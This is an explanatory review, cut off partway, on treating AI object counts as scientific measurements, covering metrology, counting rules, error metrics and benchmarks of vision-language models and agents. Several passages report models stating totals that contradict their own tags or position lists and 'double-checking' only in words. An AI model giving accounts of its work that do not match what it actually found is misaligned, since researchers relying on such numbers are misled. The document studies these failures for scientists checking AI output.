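# Using AI Counts and Positions as Scientific Data: Silent Errors, Calibration and Checking

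## What a count needs before it can serve as data

Many scientific results are counts. Biologists count the cells in a dish to see whether a drug slows their growth, astronomers count galaxies to learn how matter clumps across the universe, and particle physicists count the rare collisions that produced the particle they are looking for. Machine-learning models now do a large share of this counting, mostly because people cannot keep up with the images. A two-day recording of one mouse embryo has about 8,000 nuclei to outline across nearly 200 three-dimensional images. Nunley, Shao and colleagues (2024) ruled out outlining them by hand in *Nuclear instance segmentation and tracking for preimplantation mouse embryos*. The Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile, should record about ten billion galaxies in ten years, according to Liang, Adari and von der Linden (2025) in *Catalog-based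 detection of unrecognized blends in deep optical ground based imaging*.

A model's count is a plain number that looks the same whether it is right or badly wrong. Anyone who wants to publish it has to decide whether it is a measurement in the fairly exact sense of that word.

### A definition, a value and an uncertainty

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the vocabulary that standards bodies use for measurement. It defines measurement as obtaining by experiment a value that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity, and a note to the definition includes "counting of entities". A count therefore needs the same things as a measurement of length or voltage: a description of the quantity that suits the intended use, a procedure, and a calibrated measuring system that follows the procedure.

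The measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure, and it often differs from what the instrument responds to. JCGM's entry *measurand* gives the example of a steel rod. An engineer who wants its length at 20 °C but measures it at 23 °C gets a slightly different length and has to correct for the difference. A similar problem arises with counting models. The measurand may be the number of living cells in an image, while the model counts objects that resemble the ones in its training images.

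A value alone is also incomplete. JCGM's entry *measurement result* treats a result as an estimate that needs a stated uncertainty, unless the uncertainty is negligible for the purpose at hand. Elliott (2017), in *Measurement Assurance for Cell-based Assays*, workshop slides from the US standards institute NIST, added a requirement for evidence that the measuring system works, for instance from control experiments. By that list, "190 cells" from a model lacks both a stated uncertainty and evidence that the system works.

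### One cell or two, one galaxy or two

Two careful people can count the same image and disagree without either making a mistake, because they are counting different things. Cell division is the usual cause. A dividing cell packs its DNA into chromosomes, lines them up (metaphase), pulls them apart into two clusters (anaphase) and wraps each cluster in a new membrane (telophase). People may disagree about the stage at which one cell becomes two.

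A cell in telophase can add two, one or nothing to a count, and each answer is correct under its own protocol. Nunley and colleagues, who wanted to follow every nucleus in an embryo, labelled one nucleus in metaphase and two from anaphase onwards. Pathologists count the divisions under way in a tumour to help judge how dangerous it is. Kronqvist, Kuopio and colleagues (2002), in *Morphometrical malignancy grading is a valuable prognostic factor*, counted two chromosome clusters from one cell as a single division, and noted that another published rule did otherwise. A study of the diabetes drug metformin, *Dietary restriction-resistant human tumors harboring the PIK3CA-activating mutation H1047R*, counted even the separate clusters of telophase as one. Tabata, Uraoka and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of mitotic cell quantification via microscopy and multiple whole-slide scanners*, counted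 divisions only up to anaphase, which excluded pairs with new membranes.

A count needs a defined area as well as a defined object. Pathologists traditionally count cell divisions over "50 high-power fields", where a field is the area visible through the microscope at high magnification. *English version of Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines 2022 for gastrointestinal stromal tumor* reports that 50 fields cover about 5 mm² with an older, narrower eyepiece and 11.9 mm² with one now in common use. At the same density, twelve divisions in the larger area correspond to about five in the smaller. The guidelines recommend counting divisions per 5 mm², which takes 21 fields with the newer eyepiece, and include a conversion table for other eyepieces.

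The rule for labelling training images also defines what a model counts. In *An annotated fluorescence image dataset for training nuclear segmentation methods*, annotators marked only nuclei that were intact and in focus. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would still give too low a count for a biologist who wanted every nucleus in a thick slice of tissue.

Astronomers face a problem similar to that of counting a dividing cell. The atmosphere smears the images of galaxies, so two that lie close together on the sky can merge into one blob. When software catalogues that blob as a single object, astronomers call it an unrecognised blend. Liang and colleagues matched 138,844 objects from a ground-based catalogue against sharper images from the Hubble Space Telescope and found that about 17% were two or more sources. That percentage depends on their decision to ignore any companion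 that supplied less than about 16% of the light, since a neighbour that faint would hardly disturb the brightness and shape measurements they cared about. A census of galaxies would have to include those neighbours, which would raise the share of blends.

Ramel, Doux and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic characterization of blending with LSST and application to cluster lensing cosmology*, used a simulated sky, where they had the full list of true galaxies. They call an entry in the catalogue an "object" and the real thing a "galaxy". When they grouped galaxies and objects by position alone, linking anything within 2 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), 23% of the groups paired one galaxy with one object. When they also required the outlines to overlap, the share rose to 44% for the same sky and catalogue.

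### Three routes from an image to a number

The quickest way to count the objects in an image is to ask a vision-language model, a general AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. The answer comes with no localization, meaning no point, box or outline for each object, so a person who doubts it can only count again. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) got around this by having models place numbered tags on the image before answering. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, tagged a photograph of 25 apples. It placed 24 tags, every one on an apple, and answered 24, so the tags showed which apple it had missed. Jia and colleagues sort such errors into omissions (objects with no tag), duplicates (two tags on one object) and phantoms (tags on nothing). General models need this kind of checking. In *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of life-science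 images, errors in counting things like cells and colonies were the most common failure of every model tested.

A specialist network, trained for one measuring task, marks objects first, and ordinary software then counts the marks. Cellpose and StarDist, two widely used examples, outline cells or nuclei. Counting the marks is trivial, so the quality of the count depends on the marks themselves, which anyone can overlay on the image and compare with a person's.

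The newest route is to give the whole job to an agent, a language model that plans, writes and runs code, and uses software tools. In *BIABench*, Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026) gave agents raw microscope images and a biologist's request. The agents could call Cellpose, write their own code or operate an image-analysis program, and for counting tasks they had to deliver a table with the centre of each object. The count therefore also depends on every choice the agent makes, such as which colour channel to read or how small an object to exclude. An agent that calls a specialist network is subject to the network's errors and can add its own.

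### Two hundred cells

To judge any of these counters, someone needs a checked sample: a set of images whose true counts people have established independently of the model. They then match the model's marks with the real objects. A mark that matches a real object is a true positive, a mark that matches nothing is a false positive, and a real object without a mark is a false negative. Two fractions summarise the result. Completeness is the share of real objects that the model finds. Purity is the share of its marks that are real objects. (Machine-learning papers call them recall and precision, and pathologists such as Tabata and colleagues call completeness sensitivity.)

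Suppose a microscope field holds 200 cells. The model marks 190 objects, of which 170 are real cells and 20 are debris.

- Purity is 170/190, or 0.895.
- Completeness is 170/200, or 0.85.
- The total is 190 against 200, only 5% low.

The model missed 30 cells and counted 20 pieces of debris as cells, so the errors mostly cancelled and the total was only 5% too low. That may be accurate enough for counting cells in fields just like this one, but if the same data were used to calculate average cell size, more than a tenth of the objects averaged would be debris.

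In a case reported by Nunley and colleagues, a network named ELEPHANT drew one outline for each of an embryo's 60 nuclei, so its total was exactly right. The matching rule required the volume shared by an outline and its nucleus to be at least half of their combined volume. Two outlines failed this rule, and each counted as one false positive and one false negative. A looser rule might have accepted both, so purity and completeness also depend on how a match is defined.

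### Bias, scatter and two meanings of calibration

Tabata and colleagues had five pathologists mark dividing cells in the same 40 small regions of tumour tissue. Through the microscope they marked 41, 66, 51, 64 and 60 cells. An expert panel settled on 74 as the true number. The spread among the five counts is scatter. Their average is about 56, and the shortfall of 18 is bias, an error that keeps its direction when the measurement is repeated. Averaging reduces scatter, and JCGM notes that combining repeated readings usually lowers the uncertainty. But with five more pathologists who had the same habits, the average would be more precise and still be about 56. The measuring system can also add bias. On scanned slides, the same people marked 16 to 36% fewer dividing cells, on average, than through the microscope.

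Software makes it easy to confuse scatter with bias. Many networks return exactly the same number every time they process the same image, so repeated counts have zero scatter, but this gives no evidence about bias.

Calibration, in the older sense, measures a bias so that people can correct it. JCGM defines instrument calibration as first relating known values to the instrument's readings, then using that relation to turn a new reading into a result. For a counting model, the known values come from the checked sample. A lab might learn that the model undercounts by 5% on fields like the one above and adjust later totals, though the adjustment formula needs some care.

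Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" in a different sense. Many networks attach a confidence score to each mark, and probability calibration means that these scores match how often the marks are right, so that about 80 of 100 marks with a score of 0.8 are real. A model with calibrated scores can still count badly. The scores on those 190 marks could be perfectly calibrated, but the 30 missed cells would have no score because the model never marked them.

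### Why a crash is easier to handle

A silent failure is a wrong output that arrives in the normal format, with no error message or other sign of a problem. Pan and colleagues warn that an analysis can finish and produce plausible figures yet reach the wrong result. In their benchmark, *BIABench*, a missing output file automatically scores zero. A table of wrong positions looks normal, and the benchmark can detect the errors only because it includes the ground truth from the original study. A lab analyzing new images has no ground truth to compare its results against.

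Suppose a lab has 100 images with 200 cells each. If the software crashes on five of them, the lab knows which five and can rerun them, count them by hand or report on the other 95. Leaving them out creates a bias if the crashes all fall on the most crowded images, but people can see the gap and ask about it. If the software instead returns zero cells for those five images and nobody looks, the average drops from 200 to 190, which doesn't look odd.

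### What the count is for

NIST, which helps biotechnology laboratories compare counting methods, doubts that any single approach can meet every need and wants methods to fit their intended purpose. Most AI counts serve one of three purposes, which require very different amounts of evidence.

In a search, the model flags candidates and people inspect them. An astronomer hunting for a rare kind of galaxy can tolerate low purity, since a false find takes only a minute to reject. The astronomer does need to establish completeness, at least before claiming that there are no others, because nobody inspects what the model didn't flag. Counting only the finds that pass inspection also gives a poor total. In the example, a person who checks the 190 marks and discards the 20 that are debris is left with 170 cells, so the count goes from 5% low to 15% low.

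In a relative comparison, the question is whether one condition has more than another, and a constant error in proportion cancels out. The difficulty is showing that it is constant. Say a drug halves the cells in the field from 200 to 100, the model still finds 85% of them, and the slide carries the same 20 bits of debris:

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| True cells | 200 | 100 |
| Real cells marked | 170 | 85 |
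| Debris marked | 20 | 20 |
| Model's count | 190 | 105 |

The total is 5% low in one dish and 5% high in the other, so a 50% reduction shows up as 45%. The direction of the effect is still correct, but the same errors could easily hide a weak effect. Anyone making such a comparison needs checked images from both conditions.

An absolute count has to be accurate in itself, because it will be compared with a fixed number. Kronqvist and colleagues chose the cut-offs for their tumour grades by finding the values that best separated patients with different survival, using counts made under their own rule. Counting under another rule can put the same patient in a different grade. *Applicability of mitotic figure counting by deep learning* reports this problem in breast cancer. The automatic method found more dividing cells than people did, possibly because the people marked only unambiguous ones.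 Both sets of counts had a similar relation to patients' outcomes, so the automatic count works for ranking tumours, but it needs adapting before it can be used in an established grading system.

Absolute accuracy is also the hardest property to demonstrate. NIST points to the lack of suitable reference material, meaning samples with a trusted cell count. The standard that grew out of its work, ISO (2019), gives laboratories a way to test the quality of a counting method without such a sample, but according to its description, the test does not directly show how accurate the count is.

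## Asking a general AI model to count or locate objects

How often a general AI model counts correctly depends on the model, the image and the wording of the question, partly because of how these models produce counts.

### From patches to a number

A vision-language model cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns them into tokens, which are lists of numbers describing what each part of the image contains. In Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, one token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*). The language part of the model processes these tokens and the question through dozens of layers of computation, then writes a reply piece by piece.

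No step in this chain automatically keeps a running total. The model produces "190" as a likely next piece of text, just as it would produce "blue" if asked about a colour. It can make a tally by writing one out, for example by counting row by row or listing each object's position. Many current models also write reasoning that the user never sees. When Jia and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash for only a number, the provider still reported a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and 3,146 for images of 150 dots. A user who receives only a number can't tell whether the model made a tally.

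A model's accuracy can depend heavily on whether it tallies objects or estimates their number. Jia and colleagues had Gemini 3.7 Flash write out its reasoning about images with 80 or more dots. In 6 of 30 replies it tallied row by row, and all six totals were exact. In the other 24 it split the image into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates. These totals were exact only 8 times and fell about 7 dots short on average.

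Image size is a further problem for scientific images, whose objects may be tiny. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DecoyCount*, shrank their test images to at most 2,048 pixels on the longer side because the receiving service would have done so anyway. Suppose a micrograph 4,096 pixels wide is shrunk the same way and given to a model in which each token covers 32 × 32 pixels. A nucleus 20 pixels across shrinks to 10, and one token may have to represent about ten nuclei.

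Sending the image as separate crops keeps the detail, but an object on the border between two crops can be counted twice. Jia and colleagues tried four overlapping crops, with software to remove duplicates. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the exact count for only 3% of crowded photographs. On photographs with few, large objects, this method gave an average count of 9.9 when the true average was 6.0.

### The exact-counting range

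Jia and colleagues measured how many objects nine models can count exactly. Their main test images showed 1 to 60 black discs on a white background, in regular, random or clustered arrangements. For the two strongest models, they added images with up to 200 discs. They also used two sets of photographs, one with 8 to 80 objects per image and one with 2 to 10. The exact-counting range is the largest number of discs up to which a smoothed curve of accuracy stays at 80% or more, with only exact answers counted as correct.

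| Model | Exact-counting range, dots | Exact, photos of 8–80 objects | Exact, photos of 2–10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 52% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 51% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 12% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 25% | 66% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 14% | 59% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 22% | 74% |

Every model was nearly perfect up to four dots. Beyond that, the models' counting ranges differ by a factor of 50. The estimates of these ranges are rough, with 95% intervals of 50 to 200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 to 50 for Claude Sonnet 5. Past the end of its range, each model mostly undercounts, which biases its counts.

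Objects in photographs are much harder to count than dots. Even the strongest models gave the exact number for only about 20% of photographs with 61 to 80 objects, though they could count 150 dots. With dots on a white page, it is clear what to count and where each one ends. A microscope field is usually more like a photograph, so a lab can't use the dot results to predict accuracy on its own images. Jia and colleagues ran models at low reasoning effort where that setting was available, and higher effort might extend some of the counting ranges.

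Many measurements don't need an exact count. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) tested over 20 models on 2,480 questions. On one especially hard group, synthetic images crowded with symbols, Gemini 3.1 Pro was exactly right on 49% of images, within 5% of the truth on 79% and within 10% on 82%. That would be good enough for a rough comparison if it weren't off by more than 10% on the remaining 18%. The other models with such figures reported came within 5% on fewer than one image in five.

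These limits have changed quickly. In 2025, CountQA tested fifteen models on questions about cluttered everyday photographs, and the best got 42.9% right, according to Zhang and colleagues. Studies from that period generally found models reliable up to four or five objects. The HoloCount results show the change on identical images. On the crowded symbols, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro never gave the exact count and missed by 33 on average, against 10 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On photographs taken from drones, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 24%, while Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model released two generations later, scored 72%. Any published range therefore describes one model at one date. A lab that depends on the range can measure it with dots it draws or, better, with its own images, and repeat the test when the model changes.

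### What pointing at each object changes

Jia and colleagues had models tally objects by placing numbered tags on the image. The model gives the coordinates, drawing software adds the tags, and the model gets the tagged image back with a request to check it and add any missing tags. The software contains no detector, so every tag reflects the model's reading of the image.

The tags did little to improve accuracy. On the photographs with 2 to 10 objects, four of the nine models scored higher, but only Qwen3-VL-32B's gain (66% to 79%) was clearly larger than chance. On crowded photographs, no model improved reliably. On dots, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 36% to 50%, while GPT-5 mini fell from 48% to 18%.

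Much of the difference in accuracy came from how precisely each model could point. The typical correct tag from Gemini 3.7 Flash was 1.6 thousandths of the image's shorter side from its object, or under 2 pixels if that side is 1,000 pixels long. For GPT-5 mini, the distance was 40 pixels at the same image size. In a crowd, errors that large put tags on the background or on a neighbouring object, and the models that pointed poorly were the ones that lost accuracy.

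The tags do provide a breakdown of the errors. Across dots and crowded photographs, for every 100 real objects, Gemini 3.7 Flash left 14.5 untagged, tagged 1.3 twice and placed 12.6 tags where there was no object. That makes about 99 tags per 100 objects, so the total is nearly correct even though completeness is 85.5% and purity about 86%. This is the same pattern as in the 200-cell example, but from a real model. Some of these errors are probably artefacts of the matching, because the reference points mark only approximate centres, so a tag at one end of a long object can count as both a miss and a false mark.

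In crowded photographs, the most common mistake was missing objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed about 29 of every 100 and double-counted fewer than 2. Anyone checking such marks needs to look most carefully at the unmarked parts of the image.

Tags help a reader check a model's count only if the model takes its stated total from them. To test this, Jia and colleagues had the software delete one correct tag after the first round without telling the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the object again in 84% of runs, and its final answer matched the number of tags then visible in 84%. GPT-5 mini restored the tag in 33% of runs. Across the tagging test, GPT-5 mini's stated total matched its own tags 65% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 37% for Grok 4.5. With models like these, a neat set of tags is little evidence that the stated total is right.

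Asking the model to double-check doesn't reliably help. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 45.5% without the checking request and 39.9% with it. When asked whether any object was still untagged, the model tended to revise its estimate in words without going back to the image.

A more useful check is to change something that should not affect the count. When Gemini 3.7 Flash was told to tag the same arrays of dots in opposite orders, it reached the same total 86% of the time, about as often as when it repeated the task unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached the same total 44% of the time, compared with 65% on an unchanged repeat, and its answers for an image and its mirror image agreed 36% of the time. A lab can run this test without knowing the true counts. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right because both can share a bias.

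### Remembered numbers, crowds and reflections

Models sometimes give the usual count for a familiar object instead of the count in the picture. Vo and colleagues' *Vision Language Models are Biased* tested models on pictures of familiar subjects, edited so that the visible count differed from the well-known one. Zhang and colleagues summarise the results as 17% average accuracy and a 75.7% rate of bias towards the familiar number. Deng and colleagues ran a similar test with generated pictures, such as a lobster with one claw or a cat with three legs. Many older models scored 20 to 40%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 74%. This bias is a problem for science because unusual counts are often the interesting ones. For example, a person with Down syndrome typically has 47 chromosomes per cell, and a model biased towards the usual 46 would miss the extra one.

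Zhang and colleagues built *DecoyCount* to test for plausible wrong answers of this kind. Each of its 1,586 images contains at least one decoy that suggests a wrong count. In one, six bottles sit in packaging printed with "24"; in others, a mirror doubles the apparent count. When asked a plain question, GPT-6 Astra gave the right count 43% of the time and a count suggested by a decoy 40% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 was right 25% of the time and gave a decoy count 45% of the time. Scientific images also contain printed numbers, in scale bars and panel labels.

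Those scores don't measure performance on ordinary images, because Zhang and colleagues kept an image only if three earlier frontier models had all failed on it. Adding a short instruction that named the trap, such as telling the model to ignore numbers written in the image, raised GPT-6 Astra from 43% to 65%. A general request to count carefully added only 3 points. Small changes in wording also mattered. Replacing "are there" with "are visible" raised Gemini 3.8 Flash from 33% to 40%, correcting 246 wrong answers but making 135 right ones wrong.

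Part of what looks like miscounting is therefore a disagreement about what to count, as when two pathologists disagree about a dividing cell. A prompt for a scientific count should state the counting rules, such as whether a cell in telophase counts as one or two and how to treat cells cut by the edge of the frame. When Zhang and colleagues described a realistic purpose for the count that implied the rule without stating it, overall accuracy did not improve.

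Telling models to count one by one raised no model's score by more than about 3 points on dense or irregular scenes that lend themselves to estimating. Most of the wrong answers were ordinary miscounts that matched no decoy. Overlap and small size also reduced accuracy. In Deng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-35B scored 91% on simple counting, 65% when objects heavily overlapped, 60% when they were very small and 5% on the dense symbols.

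Models have trouble counting mixed types of object, even in clean images. Zhang and colleagues report that in VLMCountBench, a 2025 test with simple geometric shapes, models counted one kind of shape reliably but failed when an image mixed several. In one HoloCount task, models must work out how many more objects there are of one kind than of another. InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, scored 35% on this task, against 80% on simple counting. Finding the ratio of two cell types in one field is a similar task, and errors in both counts affect the ratio.

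Objects that appear more than once are harder still to count. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses 546 photographs with mirrors and glass, and a group of related questions about each, such as how many cats are visible and how many there really are. Five people answered every question in a group correctly for 96% of the groups, on average. The best of 40 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did so for 13%, and GPT-6 Astra for 3%, with each model at its strongest available reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra also had trouble counting just the visible appearances of an object, with an average error of 25%, compared with 0.6% for people. Microscopists face a similar problem when one nucleus appears in several neighbouring slices of a three-dimensional image.

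The count can also go wrong when the right answer is zero. Deng and colleagues asked 250 questions about objects that were absent from the image. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, answered 96% of them correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 55%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on the benchmark overall and the best on crowded scenes, so a high general score did not prevent a model from reporting objects that were not there. Labs can easily check for this error with images that contain none of the target, such as blank slides or untreated controls, which they usually have in large numbers.

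### Errors of a hundred or more

A counter can have a small average error and still be very wrong on a few images. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so a few large errors dominate it. Suppose two counters are tested on 100 images. One is off by 4 on every image, and the other is exact on 99 images and off by 400 on the last. Both have an MAE of 4, but the first has an RMSE of 4 and the second has an RMSE of 40.

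In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) used 500 images of everyday objects to compare language models that state a number, image generators that paint a red dot on every object, and a specialist counting network. For the generators, ordinary software counted the new red dots by comparing the painted image with the original.

The largest error must be at least RMSE² divided by MAE, because the sum of the squared errors can't exceed the largest error times the sum of the absolute errors. The last column of the table gives this minimum.

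| Counter | MAE | RMSE | Largest error is at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, stated number | 4.4 | 23.7 | 128 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, stated number | 6.7 | 19.9 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4, stated number | 8.6 | 44.4 | 229 |
| Nano Banana 2, painted dots | 7.3 | 15.5 | 33 |
| GPT-Image-2, painted dots | 8.6 | 15.6 | 28 |
| CountGD++, specialist network | 16.7 | 46.7 | 131 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-Image-2 have the same average error, but GPT-5.4's count was off by 229 or more on at least one image. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the lowest average error in the table, but its count was still off by more than 100 on at least one image. Di and colleagues suggest that the large errors come from crowded scenes. Counting with painted dots produces smaller errors in these scenes, because neighbouring dots merge and the count gradually falls too low. CountGD++, the specialist model, had the highest average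 error, which Di and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between its training images and the varied objects in this test.

Small checks also often fail to catch rare errors. If a miss of that size occurs in one image in 500, a checked sample of 50 images will contain none about nine times out of ten.

### A correct count inside, a wrong one in the answer

Several studies have found signs of the correct count inside open models that then output a wrong one. They mainly use probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from a model's internal numbers.

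Pang and colleagues began with a small model they trained on pictures of Go boards. Its language part learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training pictures had at most 49 black stones. For counts from 50 to 99, it still counted text perfectly, but its accuracy on pictures dropped to zero. Its wrong answers clustered on a few values, such as 49 (the largest count in its training pictures), 5 and 6. Yet a probe on the image tokens could tell which squares held a black stone, and the number of squares it flagged was correct up to 120. When the researchers blanked out a few of those tokens on boards with fewer than 50 stones, the stated count dropped by exactly that many, so the model was using this information. Over much of the range from 50 to 99, the model could also judge with better than 70% accuracy whether a picture had as many stones as a list had characters.

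Pang and colleagues then tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a full-size model, on small boards with up to 20 stones. Its accuracy dropped beyond about five stones, while the probe's total was off by less than 0.1 on average. They conclude that the model fails to turn an internal quantity into the right number word.

The result shows that the model registers each stone, but not that it holds the total, because the probe made a yes-or-no judgement about each square and the researchers' formula added up the answers. The boards were also unusually easy to see, because the researchers sized each stone to fill exactly one token. Real cells straddle tokens and overlap, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that real images may add errors of perception.

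*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first problem by reading the whole count from a single position, the last text token before the answer. In four small open models that counted one to nine shapes, most types of probe recovered the true count well, and from earlier layers than those that best predicted the model's eventual answer. Pushing the internal state of one model towards the correct count raised its accuracy from about 27% to 46% on one set of images, while pushing in random directions did not help. This is good evidence that the internal signal influences the answer, but the method can't be used to fix counts because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction of the push.

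They made the idea more practical by training a probe to predict errors and using it to determine when to ask the model again, which raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average. The method needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their users, and the tests included at most nine objects.

Closed models show the same kind of gap in the text of their replies. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked models to list one position per object and give a count of each type. For one image of 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed 173 positions, each matching a different shape, but stated counts that summed to 188. Over 50 such images, GPT-6.1 wrote 20 perfect lists but stated wrong counts alongside 19 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 39 perfect lists and stated wrong counts alongside all of them. Sonnet called some of the squares "diamonds",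 so Shi and colleagues needed a rule to translate the names before its lists matched. Counting the list entries with a few lines of code, instead of using the model's own total, removed 71 to 84% of the error from the same replies.

This repair worked because the lists were accurate. On aerial photographs and document pages, where the lists missed objects, switching to the list count changed little. The stated and list counts differed by 0.1 to 7.4, while the errors ranged from 5 to 46. On the synthetic scenes, asking the same model three times and combining its stated answers reduced the error by at most 23%, much less than counting the list did.

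A rival explanation is that the weakness arises earlier, in the part of the model that encodes the image. *CountVideoBench* (2026) cites work on CLIP, a widely used image encoder trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP has trouble matching a picture to "a photo of N objects" even for small N, presumably because it rarely learns to attend to number from captions. Its guesses also cluster around a few common values.

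Both explanations probably hold, for different images. When the objects are separate and easy to see, the evidence suggests that the error arises late in the process, and using code to count the model's list of objects removes much of it. In crowded real images, the models leave objects out of their lists and tags, and careful counting can't recover them. Most scientific images worth analysing automatically are in this second group.

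### Locating objects

As with outlines, a score for positions depends on the matching rule, and benchmarks use very different rules. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) had models read the coordinates of points off scatter plots, rounded to the nearest integer, and accepted only exact matches. Shi and colleagues allowed an error of 20 pixels on their dense scenes. Jia and colleagues set the limit for each image at half the typical distance between neighbouring objects, with a minimum of 15 pixels. A cell biologist would want something like this last rule, because an error of 15 pixels is harmless between isolated cells but puts the mark on the wrong cell in a dense layer.

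Asking a model to look again at higher magnification often helps it find a single target. Shi and colleagues tested models on finding a named button or menu item in a screenshot. They first asked for a rough position, then cropped the image around it and asked again. With the second look, Gemini 3.8 missed 65% fewer targets and Sonnet 5.5 missed 41% fewer, while GPT-6.1 showed no significant change.

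The Micro-OD benchmark tests whether general models can find and label cells in light-microscope images. *In-Context Adaptation of VLMs for Few-Shot Cell Detection in Optical Microscopy* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that models do better with a few annotated examples in the prompt than with none. It also reports that models with step-by-step reasoning are better at the whole task of finding cells, while simpler models without it are better at naming the type of a cell that someone has already located. The models have changed since then, but these results suggest using a specialist network to outline the cells and a general model to sort them into types.

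### When a bare number is enough

A model's count is easiest to defend on its own when the image contains a handful of clearly separate objects. It is also reasonable for triage, such as choosing which of a thousand images a person should open first, provided someone has checked how often the model reports objects in empty images. For other uses, someone needs to check the model's counts on a sample of the same kind of image. This can show how far the totals are off on average and how often they are badly off, but not why, because missed cells and counted debris can cancel out.

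Marks are necessary when the individual objects matter, as in a catalogue of galaxy positions. They are also safer when images vary from day to day, because a person can see that a model has begun to skip crowded corners. The prompt should ask for the positions first, and code should count them. The lab should also test how precisely its model points, since poorly placed marks can't be matched to objects with any confidence. Some models return unusable lists at certain settings. Shi and colleagues' software flagged 90% of Gemini 3.8's lists as defective at one reasoning setting and 12% at the default.

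Dots painted by an image generator also need to be copied onto the original image before anyone inspects them. Di and colleagues found that two older OpenAI generators, GPT-Image-1 and 1.5, sometimes redrew the scene while adding the dots, and in one case invented new designs for the bottle caps they were meant to mark. A person checking the new picture might find that the dots perfectly match objects that were never in the original.

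## Letting an AI agent run the whole analysis

Models that count directly from the image miss objects when it is crowded. An agent can avoid this by running a specialist network or its own code on the full-resolution data. Its errors then come mostly from how it sets up the software, and they are harder to spot than an object left unmarked.

### From raw data to a table

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the request and writes a command. A program called a harness runs the command and returns the output to the model, usually as text. The loop repeats until the model writes a final message.

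*ROOAGENT* (Desai, 2026) describes a simple agent for particle physics. A physicist asks in plain English how many collisions meet some condition. The model picks one of 18 tools and fills in its settings, and ROOT, the field's standard analysis software, does the counting. The arithmetic is reliable, so errors come from the settings or from the meaning of the question. In one test, the agent reported 181,932 collisions in which every jet (a spray of particles from a quark or gluon) had a momentum above 20 GeV. But the jets in these files should already have passed a cut at 25 GeV. If so, the condition excludes no collision that has jets, and the total depends on whether collisions with no jets count as meeting it.

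Desai's summary of 20 tests has 19 ticks, but a tick means only that the agent produced a result, "not necessarily a correct one". The single cross is for a test in which the agent couldn't find a table named "Events" in a file that calls it "events" and asked for the right name, which would not lead anyone to publish a wrong number.

Johanns, Moor and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-J*, gave an agent a longer job from a published study of *Leishmania*, a parasite that multiplies inside its host's cells. The study had asked whether this growth goes along with the death of the host cell. The agent received a film of living cells, a picture of the same cells after a stain had marked the dying ones, and outlines of 45 parasites that experts had drawn. It wrote a workflow with five steps:

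1. Align the stained picture with the last frame of the film.
2. Estimate each parasite's growth from its red and green fluorescence.
3. Outline the nuclei, and call a nucleus dying if its stain is brighter than an automatic threshold.
4. Assign each parasite to the nearest nucleus within a fixed distance.
5. Run the statistics and draw the plots.

Seven parasites had no nucleus within the distance limit. The workflow classified 89% of cases correctly, but it missed half of the dying cells, which accounted for all of its errors. Those figures imply that about 22% of the parasites were in dying cells, while the workflow put the share at only 11%. The agent named its own distance limit and brightness threshold as possible causes, but it had still used both settings to produce the results.

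A cell count depends on similar choices, such as how bright a pixel must be and when two touching shapes count as one. The agent then has to save the right version of the table. Each choice may be one line in a script of several hundred. The data are usually too large for the agent to read, so it can inspect little of what its choices do to the images. One task in BIABench, the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, supplies 5.1 GB of images, so the agent has to work from numbers and a few rendered views.

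### Sixteen published studies as tests

Pan and colleagues turned 16 published studies into tasks. In each task, the agent must report the quantity that the study's conclusion depended on, and the instructions forbid it to look up the paper. The tasks range from outlining nuclei in ten small tissue images to tracking bacteria through an 800-frame film.

Each run gets two scores between 0 and 1. The outcome score compares the delivered files with the original study's results. For the process score, an AI judge (Claude Sonnet 5) grades the code, logs and figures against a checklist written by experts, with items such as whether the agent chose a method that can separate touching cells and whether it treated all conditions identically. Every agent attempted every task three times.

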